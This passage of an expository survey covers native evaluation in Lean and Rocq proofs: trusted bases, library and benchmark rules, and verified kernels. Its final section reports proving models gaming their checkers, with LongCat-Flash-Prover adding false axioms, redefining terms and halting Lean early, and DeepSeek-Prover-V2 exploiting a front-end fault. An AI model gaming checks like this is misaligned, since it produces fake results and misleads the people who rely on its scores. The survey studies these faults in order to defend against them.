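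An author who can't avoid native evaluation can at least make the second opinion easier to get. Alongside the theorem P, the author can publish the weaker statement

> if check(certificate) = true, then P

with a proof that uses no native evaluation. Comparator can judge this statement with only the standard axioms permitted, and every independent checker can verify it. The reader then knows exactly which equation still depends on a compiler, and can evaluate it with any program they trust.

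## Rules set by libraries, benchmarks and authors

Someone auditing a single proof can judge each native computation individually, but a library with many contributors or a benchmark that scores proofs automatically needs a rule that applies to every proof. Mathlib and at least one major benchmark forbid native evaluation. Many people who verify software depend on it, though, and Rocq users treat it as routine.

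### Mathlib's ban

Mathlib rejects any proof that uses `native_decide`. Moreira-Rosa (2025), in *About native_decide*, asked whether this meant the tactic was harmful even when nobody was trying to exploit it. Weiyi Wang was happy to use it in personal projects but thought a Mathlib maintainer should be more pessimistic, because the idea that Mathlib could be wrong is "contagious", even if it isn't true. This argument is more about reputation than risk, but it makes sense for a library. If a basic lemma in Mathlib used native evaluation, its axiom would be listed for every theorem that relied on the lemma, including theorems by people who had never chosen to trust the compiler.

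The ban affects Mathlib little, since most of its proofs don't involve heavy computation. When Carneiro and Böving argued about `bv_decide` in May 2025, neither Mathlib nor Batteries, a smaller general-purpose library, used the tactic. Avoiding `native_decide` had a larger effect on Moreira-Rosa's project, which checks the physical dimensions of equations. The project used `native_decide` during development, with a warning wherever it appeared, and the kernel-checked proofs that replaced it were about ten times slower.

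For a long time only human reviewers enforced the ban. In May 2025 Rothgang pointed out that Mathlib's automatic checks would let `native_decide` through, and wrote a linter, a program that warns about unwanted code. Damiano Testa asked whether it should look for the axiom `ofReduceBool` instead of the tactic, since the axiom was the real concern. Kyle Miller replied that the tactic always used the axiom, and at first thought an axiom check would be enough. Miller then decided that a linter was also worth having, because it gives quick feedback and can show why Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic. The linter would have to recognise `decide +native` and a longer spelling with the same effect. Miller suggested flagging any `decide` command containing the word "native", even though this would also catch `decide -native`, which switches native evaluation off.

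Eric Wieser was concerned about how much computation checking axioms would take. A linter that traced the axioms behind each theorem separately would go through the same basic lemmas repeatedly. A single pass over the finished library can store each lemma's result and reuse it. Julian Berman proposed running nanoda, which would check the axioms and recheck the proofs at the same time.

Mathlib now checks both source text and axioms for `native_decide`. Its documentation page *Linter against deprecated syntax* lists an option that flags the tactic in source text. The daily nanoda run uses a list of permitted axioms and catches uses that a search of the source text would miss. This list kept working when Lean 4.29 changed how `native_decide` records its results, while a linter that looked only for `ofReduceBool` would have stopped catching the tactic without any warning.

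### The Equational Theories Project

The Equational Theories Project, started by Terence Tao, studies which laws about a single binary operation ◇ on a set imply which others. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because y can be x. The project's 4,694 laws give about 22 million questions. Lean proofs directly settle 597,582 of them, and the other answers follow by chaining, since A implies C if A implies B and B implies C.

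In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) asked how far people could trust these results. David Renshaw answered that the project collects the axioms behind every theorem with a special tag. But Andrés Goens pointed out that the chaining step was still part of the trusted base, since no Lean theorem covered the complete table of answers. Participants had discussed a final theorem that would cover it, and Shreyas Srinivas recalled that the unfinished version used `native_decide`.

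Leaving that theorem out kept the main result free of native evaluation but didn't make the table more reliable. Readers still have to trust the program that does the chaining, which has no soundness theorem. With `native_decide`, they would have had to trust only the compiled execution of a program whose logic Lean had checked. A ban on native evaluation therefore helps if authors replace it with a kernel-checked proof, but it can do harm if they move the computation out of Lean.

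Carneiro and Böving also debated `ofReduceBool` on the project's forum, in a thread that began as a discussion about upgrading Lean. Carneiro thought the axiom was useful only for confirming that a proof didn't depend on it, since readers couldn't tell which tool had introduced it. Srinivas had the same complaint about Veil, a verification tool that by default trusts an outside solver and records the solver's results as theorems proved by `sorry`. In a large project, these theorems look just like unfinished work. Carneiro agreed that `bv_decide` proofs were "blending into the crowd", even if everyone considered the tool a good use of native evaluation.

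Böving suggested that the axiom report could print the expression Lean evaluated. The named axioms that Breitner announced in 2026 come close to this. A team that trusts its members can use the names to allow `bv_decide` and forbid `native_decide`.

### Why software verifiers accept bv_decide

Carneiro told the mathematicians in the Equational Theories Project that none of them would ever use `bv_decide`. Böving answered that `bv_decide` had research and industrial users elsewhere, and that their problems were rarely small. The circuits it builds grow with the number of bits, or with the square of that number for some operations. Long multiplication of two 64-bit numbers takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 one-bit products before any addition. Böving thought a separate tool designed for the kernel could handle small cases, such as 8-bit arithmetic, but saw no demand for one.

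Whether `bv_decide` enlarges the trusted base depends on what it replaces. Mathematicians would usually otherwise write a proof that the kernel checks in full, so the tactic would enlarge the trusted base for Mathlib. Someone who verifies software might otherwise use a tool like Veil in its default mode and trust the solver's answer. In that case, `bv_decide` makes the trusted base smaller, because Lean checks the solver's certificate with a program that has been proved sound.

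Users of verified software already depend on a compiler to turn it into machine code, which makes it easier to accept trusting one to check proofs as well. However, testing may reveal a compiler error in the finished program, while an error during proof checking can lead the proof assistant to accept a false claim about a program that nobody then thinks to test.

### Rocq and CompCert

Rocq users need no special permission to run `vm_compute`. It adds no axiom, so a project that forbids all axioms still allows it. A tactic can also call it without the user knowing. A Rocq project that wanted a rule like Mathlib's would have to search its proof terms for casts.

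CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program. Monniaux and Boulmé found a few direct calls to `vm_compute` in it and none to `native_compute`, though tactics may make further calls indirectly. The virtual machine behind `vm_compute` once had a bug with large data types.

Even so, Monniaux and Boulmé think a bug in Coq is very unlikely to have made CompCert's proof wrong by accident. A developer would have to trigger the bug unintentionally, in code that looked harmless to anyone inspecting it. The bug would also have to let through an incorrect optimisation that applied so rarely that tests missed it. This argument is convincing for CompCert, but it depends on the developers being honest and on people reading the code.

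Avoiding `native_compute` also protects CompCert less than it would protect a mathematical theorem. Coq's extractor translates CompCert's definitions into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns them into a working program. CompCert's users have to trust both the extractor and the compiler, however the proofs were checked.

CompCert's developers are stricter about outside code. CompCert calls ordinary OCaml functions for some tasks, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers, but it has no axioms about how these functions behave. Monniaux and Boulmé show how such an axiom could cause problems. If an axiom states that a function always returns at least 3, but the OCaml code returns 0, Coq can prove that a test returns true while the compiled test returns false. A faulty `implemented_by` annotation causes the same kind of mismatch in Lean. CompCert's developers avoid this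 mismatch by treating the outside functions' results as suggestions, which verified code can check.

### Benchmarks and competitions

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark led by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. A solution counts only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The written rule lists `sorryAx` and `ofReduceBool` as examples of forbidden axioms.

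*Formal Conjectures* cites two older benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench, as precedents for using Lean's kernel to check whether a solution is correct. But the kernel also accepts native proofs, so a benchmark needs a separate rule about axioms to exclude them. *Formal Conjectures* publishes fixed versions of its problems for several Lean releases, including 4.27 and 4.29. `native_decide` uses `ofReduceBool` in 4.27 and a newly named axiom in 4.29. The benchmark's rule excludes both because it lists the axioms that are allowed. A benchmark that only banned `ofReduceBool` would have unintentionally begun accepting native proofs after an upgrade.

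Differences between such rules can affect rankings. Systems now routinely solve over 99 per cent of the miniF2F benchmark, so accepting or rejecting a few solutions could change the order at the top. Some of the published solutions from Kimina, a model trained to write Lean proofs, use `native_decide`.

A strict rule is especially important for open problems, because a result can't be checked against a known answer. *Formal Conjectures* treats the first accepted proof as a discovery. Its organisers also run comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify, to catch submissions that change the Lean environment to make the statement easier to prove. People inspect every claimed solution to an open problem.

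SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a 2026 competition, uses questions from the Equational Theories Project. For each pair of laws, a contestant's program has to submit either a Lean proof that the first implies the second or a finite counterexample, which is a table for the operation ◇ that satisfies the first law and violates the second. The organisers supply their own tactic, `decideFin!`, which evaluates the table exhaustively. Confirming a six-variable law on a five-element table means trying 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and an author might otherwise use `native_decide` for a check of that size.

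The competition's judge classes a proof with a banned axiom as incomplete, just like a proof with `sorry`. It also rejects any submission that contains one of nine banned words. `native_decide` isn't one of them, so whether the judge accepts a native proof depends on which axioms it allows. To test the judge, the organisers run it on 79 sample submissions. Many are attempts to get round the rules, for example by adding an axiom, and the rest are valid proofs that the judge once wrongly rejected.

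None of these rules can detect whether a problem is stated as its author intended. Misstated problems were the main complaint when Liu (2025) announced *CombiBench*, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems from the team behind Kimina. Jason Rute examined the first three problems and counted two and a half errors. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so the theorem was trivially true. Joseph Myers found mistakes in several Olympiad problems, and Kim Morrison warned that the sample suggested almost every statement was wrong. Myers thought the mistakes probably invalidated the leaderboard, because models might have solved problems that the mistakes had made easier, and he asked the team to publish all the solutions. Liu's team corrected the errors Rute had reported and promised to check the rest.

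Niels Voss raised a different problem with questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof. One asks for the value of

> Σ (−1)ᵏ · C(n, k) · 10ᵏ, for k from 0 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The intended answer is (−9)ⁿ. But a model could give the sum itself as the answer and prove in one step that the two are equal. The proof would need no suspicious axiom and would pass every kernel. Liu replied that CombiBench's evaluation took this into account.

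*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its set of solved problems and simpler supporting facts, 14 of which didn't match the original. Only three of these were weaker than intended, and four were impossible to prove. A benchmark can enforce its axiom rule automatically, but finding errors like these still requires people to read the statements, with help from models that try to prove and disprove them.

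### Authors who state what they trust

Authors can set their own rules for the proofs they publish, and in 2026 they commonly stated in their papers what a reader has to trust. Some ruled out native evaluation, as the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh project did, and others listed what Lean ran natively, as Hellwig did.

An author's statement that a proof uses native evaluation is most useful when it lists the programs that ran and any replacement annotations the author added. Readers who are told only that "this proof uses `native_decide`" know that they have something to investigate, but not what it is. Authors can also be too generous, as Szeider was about PBLean, so the axiom report and the source code are still worth checking.

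### Should native_decide become trusted?

In GasStationManager's discussion of December 2025, Olšák argued for eventually trusting `native_decide` because the kernel will never compete with compiled code on speed, so people will keep wanting to prove things by native evaluation. Olšák thought that Lean's developers could in principle remove the main objections by proving the compiler correct and by making the tactic either record which unsafe functions a computation used or allow only a reviewed set of them.

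Böving, who works on the compiler, didn't want to verify it, because the developers would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed the code. Böving thought separate, trustworthy evaluators were more realistic, and Olšák had no objection to those. Böving also thought native evaluation already worked well for people who run their own decision procedures. On this view, the tactic is safe enough when nobody hostile supplies the program, which a proof's author can often guarantee but a reader who receives the proof from a stranger can't.

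Morrison wanted the owners of AI systems to turn `native_decide` off by default. GasStationManager had observed that models mostly used it for small calculations, such as the base cases of an induction. The kernel can often do these calculations, so the models would lose little and readers would have fewer axioms to check. Morrison also hoped that new automation would soon produce efficient kernel-checked proofs for such cases.

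Morrison's default is compatible with Böving's view, because Böving's users, who need native evaluation for certificates of hundreds of megabytes or more, can turn it on deliberately. The default is harder to reconcile with Olšák's long-term aim, because if Lean had a native evaluator as trustworthy as its kernel, there would be little reason to keep models from using it.

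## Replacing native evaluation or verifying the evaluator

Lean has no native evaluator as trustworthy as its kernel, but an author can often do without one. Some computations run well enough in the kernel once rewritten, and a tactic or a model can sometimes prove the same statement by ordinary proof steps. Developers of other proof assistants have proved a fast evaluator correct. All of these options take time or labour, and most work only up to a certain problem size.

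### Rewriting the computation for the kernel

A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴*, proved it in Lean up to that limit, with every calculation done by the kernel. Three facts make the search manageable:

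1. If n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all powerful, n is odd. Otherwise either n or n + 2 would be twice an odd number, and 2 would divide it only once.
2. Every odd powerful number has the form a²b³, where a and b are odd and no square above 1 divides b. A program can therefore generate these numbers directly instead of testing every candidate.
3. Two odd powerful numbers that differ by 2 are neighbours in a sorted list of such numbers, because the only number between them is even.

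The program lists the odd powerful numbers in an interval and picks out neighbours that differ by 2. Only seven such pairs exist below 10¹⁴, starting with 25 and 27. For each pair, a short proof shows that the number in the middle isn't powerful. For example, 26 is 2 × 13.

To make the program suit the kernel, Mian and Siddique avoided well-founded recursion and gave every loop an explicit fuel counter. They also wrote their own square-root function, a binary search with 64 units of fuel, which is enough for any number below 2⁶⁴. (Since Lean 4.27 the kernel copes better with some well-founded recursion, so a new project might not need to go this far.)

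Memory was the other obstacle. A single check up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but a check up to 10⁹ passed 1.7 GB and never finished, because the kernel keeps all the intermediate expressions of a computation. Mian and Siddique therefore split the range into intervals and proved one soundness theorem that applies to all of them. Each interval needs one Boolean check in its own process, which releases its memory at the end. The first check is, schematically:

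```
theorem chunk_0000 :
  checkChunkT 1 10310522 2500 bTable1e14 [25, 70225] = true := by
  decide +kernel
```

This theorem states that the list for the interval from 1 to 10,310,522 has 2,500 entries and that the pairs in it start at 25 and 70,225. A Python program computed these expected values. Nobody has to trust the program, because a wrong value would make the check return false.

A first version, which went up to 10¹², had 320 intervals and took 16 processor-hours. The first interval took 3.8 seconds and the last took between 242 and 305 seconds, although each had a list of about 2,500 entries. Most of the time went to retesting the same values of b for square factors in successive intervals. Mian and Siddique put the allowed values of b in a table, which the kernel checks once, and the same 320 intervals then took 40 minutes. With the table, the run up to 10¹⁴ had 3,204 intervals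 and took about 30 processor-hours. No interval needed more than 61 seconds or 6.9 GB.

If compiled code is 100 to 1,000 times faster here, as in other projects, native evaluation would have taken between 2 and 18 minutes. Thirty hours is reasonable for a final proof, especially since separate processors can share the intervals. But the method won't reach as far as unverified programs, which have searched up to 10²². Mian and Siddique think 10¹⁶ is plausible with roughly ten times the kernel time.

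An automatic check enforces the ban on `native_decide`. After every change, it inspects the axioms behind 61 named theorems and then behind 260 theorems across the library. It rejects missing proofs, any axiom with `_native` in its name, and anything else beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It rechecks the conditional theorem that there is no triple below the limit if all the interval certificates hold. It doesn't rebuild the certificates themselves, because that would exceed the free computing time available for automatic tests.

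Mian and Siddique publish logs and axiom reports from the machine that built the certificates. A sceptical reader should rebuild the certificates instead of relying on the logs. During development, one of the project's scripts recorded an aborted check of the table as a success.

An author who moves a large computation into the kernel should also test the proof in other checkers. Carneiro's lean4lean limits nested calls to prevent endless recursion, and proofs by reflection are the most likely to reach that limit. A valid proof could therefore pass the official kernel but fail in an independent checker.

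### Simplification lemmas where the kernel gets stuck

Rewriting every loop isn't always practical, particularly when other code depends on the existing program. In *PastaLean*, Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil (2026) kept their program and changed how Lean evaluates it.

PastaLean translates Python programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them. It also checks types and records the evidence for each verdict in a certificate. For example, if a function uses the variable `buf` as both a string and an integer, the certificate records both uses and the verdict that no type fits them. A Boolean checker then recomputes each verdict from the recorded evidence.

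PastaLean can write this check as a Lean file, but `decide` and `rfl` both got stuck on it because the functions that compare types use well-founded recursion. Gupta and colleagues didn't want to add an axiom to every file, so they wrote a tactic that uses the functions' equation lemmas. Lean proves these lemmas automatically, and each one describes one step of a function, as the general equation for `mygcd` does. Lean's simplifier rewrites the check with these lemmas until only `true` is left, and the kernel verifies the resulting proof term.

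All 181 files that PastaLean produced in this way compiled, and their proofs depend only on the three standard axioms. The largest certificate exceeded Lean's default recursion limit, which suggests the method would scale poorly to much larger ones.

Part of the checking stays outside the kernel. The checker confirms that a certificate belongs to a particular program by computing a hash, a short number derived from the program's text. The hash function has no definition the kernel can unfold. The checker also looks up declared types in a hash map. Gupta and colleagues therefore split the checker in two. The Lean file proves that the verdicts follow from the evidence, and a compiled program checks that the certificate matches the source. Neither half traces a recorded use of `buf` back to a line of Python, so a certificate with an invented use could still pass.

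### Ordinary proofs written by a tactic

Lean's developers released a general tool of this kind in 2026. The `cbv` tactic evaluates an expression in roughly the order that a compiled program would, working out the arguments of a function before calling it (the name stands for "call by value"). *Cbv Evaluator*, a page of Lean's documentation, explains that the tactic runs on top of the simplifier and builds a proof along the way. It deals with conditions first where it can, so that it doesn't evaluate branches it will never need. For Euclid's algorithm on 6 and 4, the proof amounts to the chain

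> mygcd 6 4 = mygcd 4 2 = mygcd 2 0 = 2

where each step applies a theorem about `mygcd`.

*Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly* (Różowski, 2026) announced the `cbv` tactic in February. One example defines the Fibonacci numbers recursively, each as the sum of the previous two, and states that the 200th is divisible by 3. `cbv` proves this, although `rfl` fails. `native_decide` would not help, because a compiled program that followed the definition literally would make about 9 × 10⁴¹ calls. `cbv` presumably succeeds because the simplifier reuses earlier results.

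Różowski also showed `decide_cbv`, a version for decidable propositions. It proves that 100,999 is a prime power and that 15 is not. Plain `decide` had failed to prove the statement about 15 for another user.

`cbv` became available in Lean 4.29 in March. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026) reports that the tactic stopped being experimental in May. Users can now limit its number of steps, and it no longer evaluates P in "m < n or P" when m < n is true.

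The tactic is close to one that Jason Rute had suggested in Voss's discussion a year earlier, which would be trustworthy, cover the common uses of `native_decide`, and grow over time. Carneiro thought such a tactic would be very useful if it kept to pure computation and ignored replacement annotations.

But unlike a proof by conversion, a `cbv` proof gets longer with the number of steps, so the tactic suits the base case of an induction much better than a search through millions of cases.

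### Ordinary proofs written by a model

A language model can also look for a different proof of the same goal, which needn't follow the computation. In December 2025, GasStationManager published ReplaceNativeDecide, an agent that runs in Claude Code. Each time the user calls it, the agent tries to replace one use of `native_decide` in a file with an explicit proof.

GasStationManager proposed calling a use of `native_decide` verified if the same goal also has a Lean proof without it. An author could then keep the short, fast proof for everyday work and the longer one for reassurance. If the agent's other attempts fail, it is instructed to trace the computation by proving each of the program's steps.

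GasStationManager tried the agent on AI-written proofs, using the solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by Harmonic's proving system Aristotle and a few of Kimina's published miniF2F solutions. Every replacement eventually succeeded, although some took longer than others. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because GasStationManager gave no count of the replacements and no running times, and the computations were mostly small.

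Henrik Böving objected that tracing can't work for the computations that need native evaluation most. A SAT solver's certificate may take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. A trace showing that a program checked it correctly would add a few gigabytes, and the kernel would have as much trouble with the trace as with the certificate. Translating the certificate directly into a Lean proof is trivial by comparison, so the trace gains nothing. Szeider's timings for PBLean support the objection, since explicit proof terms became too slow at a few hundred lines of certificate. GasStationManager agreed and said the agent was mainly for double-checking small calculations in AI proofs.

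### Verified evaluators in other systems

For large computations, the most direct remedy is to prove that the fast evaluator gives the answers the logic requires. This approach has gone furthest in the HOL family of proof assistants, which includes HOL Light and HOL4.

Much of that work relies on CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML. Its developers proved in HOL4 that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and its developers proved that every theorem it accepts is valid in higher-order logic. The proof applies to the machine code that runs, so it also covers the compilation. Candle's developers then added a fast evaluation function called compute to the kernel and extended the proof to cover this function.

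Compute works on a deliberately small language. Its only data are natural numbers and pairs, and its functions can't take other functions as arguments. The user gives it the expression to evaluate, together with theorems that state the equations of the functions involved. An interpreter in the kernel evaluates the expression and returns a theorem that it equals the result. Compute has nothing like `implemented_by`, so the author of a proof can't substitute other code.

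Before compute can run an ordinary definition, somebody has to translate it into numbers and pairs and prove that the two versions agree. For example, the list [5, 7] could become the nested pair (5, (7, 0)).

HOL4 has adopted the same method under the name cv_compute, with tools that automate much of the translation. But HOL4 runs on an ordinary ML compiler, so the guarantee doesn't extend to its machine code as it does in Candle.

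In Rocq, researchers have verified a form of extraction, which translates Rocq definitions into OCaml programs. The verified version produces code in an intermediate language that the OCaml compiler can process further. With it, users of a program like CompCert could avoid having to trust the unverified extractor. But `vm_compute` and `native_compute` have their own translations, which this work doesn't cover. An extracted program also runs outside Rocq, so its answer can be used in a Rocq proof only if somebody adds it as an axiom.

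| System | What the proof covers | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| CakeML | compilation from ML to machine code | HOL4, which checked the proof; the formal model of the processor; the operating system and hardware |
| Candle's compute | the evaluator and the rest of the kernel, down to machine code | the same as for CakeML |
| HOL4's cv_compute | the method, through the proof for Candle | HOL4's own implementation and the ML compiler that built it |
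| Verified extraction for Rocq | translation into the OCaml compiler's intermediate language | the formal description of Rocq's logic; the rest of the OCaml compiler; its runtime |

### Why Lean's compiler remains unverified

Lean's compiler handles a much larger language than compute does. In May 2025, Voss guessed that verifying Lean's compiler would be harder than verifying CompCert and might take tens of millions of dollars of labour. Carneiro said that complete trust in an executable needs a system such as CakeML, CompCert or Metamath Zero (a small proof checker that Carneiro designed), and that this is "not in lean's future".

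Carneiro had also considered what it would take for lean4lean to accept `native_decide`. Someone would have to formalize the compiler's intermediate language, then prove that the code in it corresponds to the definition given to the kernel. This proof is harder because Lean discards the common starting point from which it derives both.

Rute thought there were easier ways to gain trust, such as removing the known exploits so that proving a false theorem would at least require a real compiler bug. Carneiro suggested that this might only require restricting `implemented_by` and `extern` to an approved list and tracking the axioms behind `csimp` theorems. Lean would have to do this while compiling, because a finished file contains the compiled code but no record of the replacements that went into it.

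In December 2025, Böving, speaking for the developers, rejected Olšák's idea of a verified compiler because of the work needed to maintain its proofs. Olšák replied that any verified software has the same maintenance problem. Böving preferred separate trusted engines, of which Candle's compute is an example.

To get around this, Alfredo Moreira-Rosa suggested that if the compiler had a correctness proof, a variant of `native_decide` could use it to write out a proof term for each computation. Later changes to the compiler then wouldn't affect existing proofs. Weiyi Wang expected these terms to be huge, and Olšák added that large terms would lose the speed people wanted from native evaluation. The compiler also had no specification to be proved against, and a specification would have to settle awkward questions such as what happens when a value changes type, which was the source of Hernández's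 contradiction.

By October 2026 the developers had softened their position. De Moura wrote that they want to verify parts of the compiler, but he didn't name the parts or give a date. The labour required is a weaker objection than it was in 2025, because an AI model has since written a complete verified kernel. Maintenance is still a problem, though the developers are getting some experience of it with the kernel. While Arthur Adjedj renovates the official kernel, Joachim Breitner makes the same changes in the verified one and patches its proof. Maintaining the verified kernel successfully wouldn't fully answer Böving's objection, because a compiler is much larger than a kernel.

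### Two verified kernels

The verified kernel is con-leche, one of the checkers that `lake check --paranoid` runs. According to de Moura, it is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a consistency proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

An environment is the collection of definitions and theorems that a kernel has accepted. The consistency theorem states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which each type corresponds to a set and each expression to a member of its type's set. False corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False.

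The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system like Lean can't prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through. But Claude's proof would have to have hit that bug, which is much less likely than a programming error somewhere in an unverified kernel.

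Although con-leche is verified, it checks all of Mathlib with 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, and it finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. This is encouraging for another of Rute's suggestions, which was to make kernel evaluation faster and prove the improvements correct. Carneiro had told Voss that the official kernel's algorithm was "not really optimized at all". But Mathlib contains little heavy computation, so these figures don't show how fast con-leche would run a large Boolean checker.

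Con-leche shares a weak point with `native_decide`. The consistency theorem is about con-leche as defined in Lean's logic, but the program people run is produced by Lean's compiler and uses Lean's runtime and large-number library. A fault in any of these could make the compiled program accept a proof that con-leche, as defined, would reject. The counter overflow found in August 2026, for instance, was in the runtime.

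Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. To connect the two, Breitner used Aeneas, which turns Rust code into Lean functions that people can prove theorems about. The proof shows that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, meaning that con-ron behaves only in ways the algorithm allows. Con-ron is compiled with the Rust compiler and runs without Lean's runtime.

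A false proof would now have to get past two different compilers and runtimes. If a fault in Lean's compiler makes con-leche accept it, con-ron, which uses Rust's compiler, should still reject it, and vice versa. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug. The two kernels share a formal description of Lean's logic and a consistency theorem, so their agreement would mean little if the description were wrong or the theorem didn't state what people think it does. Nanoda and lean4lean help guard against such errors because other people designed them. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be complete within a few months.

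Con-leche and con-ron check proof terms, not the results of `native_decide`. Since Breitner's redesign, each of those results reaches the kernel as an axiom, which any kernel must accept without proof. The consistency theorem can't cover arbitrary axioms either, because someone could declare one that states `False`.

An author could apply the method behind con-ron to the computation itself by translating the Boolean checker into Rust, using Aeneas to prove that the translation refines the Lean definition, and running both versions on the same input. The answer would still enter Lean as an axiom. But if both versions returned true, the axiom could be false only if two separate compilers or runtimes had failed on the same input, or if the proof connecting the versions contained a mistake. This takes far more work than writing a second checker in Python, and is probably worth it only for a checker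 that many theorems will use.

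## Native evaluation when models are rewarded for accepted proofs

An author can write a second evaluator for one important checker, but nobody can do this for every proof that a model writes during training. A program has to accept or reject each of these proofs quickly, and training then makes the kinds of proof it accepts more common. A fault in native evaluation can therefore do more damage during training than when a human writes the proofs.

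### How training multiplies a rare fault

Many theorem-proving models learn by reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For Lean proofs, one round typically goes like this:

1. The model receives a formal statement and writes a group of candidate proofs, for example 16.
2. Lean checks each proof.
3. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1, and a rejected proof earns 0.
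4. The update makes the model more likely to write the proofs that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that this crude signal raised a small Kimina model's score on miniF2F from 63.1 to 68.4 per cent, and that two of three more elaborate rewards did slightly worse.

A common version of the update, called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gives a proof with reward r the weight

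> A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

If Lean accepts 8 of the 16 proofs, each accepted proof has a weight of 1. If it accepts only one, that proof has a weight of 3.9. The sole accepted proof of a hard statement therefore influences the model most, and it is also the kind most likely to be a false success.

To see why, suppose that the checker wrongly accepts 1 attempt in 10,000, whatever the statement. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

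> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

The effect of false proofs on training depends on how often the model finds real ones. If one attempt in ten produces a real proof, a million attempts give about 100,000 real proofs and 100 false ones, which hardly matter. If only one attempt in 100,000 produces a real proof, a million attempts give about 10 real proofs and still 100 false ones. About 91 per cent of the accepted proofs are then false, so the model learns mostly from false proofs.

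If training made false and real proofs more common in the same proportion, there would still be ten false proofs to each real one. Once Lean accepted half of the model's attempts, about 45 per cent of all attempts would be false proofs and fewer than 5 per cent would be real. The outcome could be worse, because a trick that produces a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, whereas a real proof usually settles only one.

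### Faults that models have exploited

In May 2025, Lean users were discussing a fault that the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had exploited. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) identifies at least three of the model's claimed proofs as faulty, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. The fault was in Lean's front end, which reads a file and runs its tactics, and did not involve native evaluation. A tactic could leave a step unproved while an unrelated error stopped Lean from printing its usual warning. Lean then reported no problem, although the theorem had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. Lean 4.20.0 fixed this.

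There is no evidence that the model was trying to cheat. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) found that the unproved step in the miniF2F proof was a failed attempt to prove a true statement, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Jason Rute suspected that the step might have looked legitimate in the model's own reasoning, but the model's reward was the same whether or not it was trying to cheat.

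Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much the fault could inflate a score in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench's 659 problems, using Lean 4.15.0, which still had the fault. In some runs the model only sampled proofs, and in others a tree search used the results of Lean's checks to decide which proof plans to pursue. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`.

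| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | After the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Quadrupling the number of samples raised the apparent score by five problems, but only one of the five was a real gain. On miniF2F, where the same model solved between 75 and 83 per cent of the problems, the audit removed nothing. The calculation predicts this, because false successes make up a large share only where real ones are rare. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, since the model also did poorly on two sets of physics problems, and none of its faulty proofs compiled there. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it lacked the physics knowledge to write the surrounding code that the exploit needed.

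The model's weights stayed fixed in these experiments, but *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes what happened during training. About 80 steps into reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs jumped. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to stay the same, but the model could edit the rest of the file. It had learned to redefine terms in the theorem so that the theorem became trivial, to add false axioms, and to make Lean stop reading before it reached the theorem. The team counted nine such methods.

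The team wrote a stricter check, which compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, and resumed training from step 80. It then tested the model from the faulty run, at step 100, and the model from the repaired run, at step 96, on the same 1,024 statements:

| Requirement | Faulty reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
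| The file also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

Of the 999 proofs that the original reward would have accepted, 713 were fake. The faulty reward also seems to have led the model to produce fewer valid proofs. That model produced 286, while the other produced 499 after about as much training.

### native_decide in models' proofs

None of the LongCat team's nine methods uses native evaluation, but models do use `native_decide`. When GasStationManager ran the checking tool SafeVerify on Kimina's published miniF2F solutions, 11 failed because they contained the tactic, and all the others passed. In one of the 11, `native_decide` only counted the members of a small set. By December 2025, GasStationManager also knew of proofs by Harmonic's Aristotle and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that used `native_decide`, and considered most uses of it in AI proofs benign.

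*LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a sample proof outline for a Putnam problem, which uses `native_decide` to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The kernel could confirm this almost instantly, so the model probably used `native_decide` by default. Rewarding accepted proofs gives `native_decide` some advantage over `decide`, because it works on more goals and usually finishes sooner.

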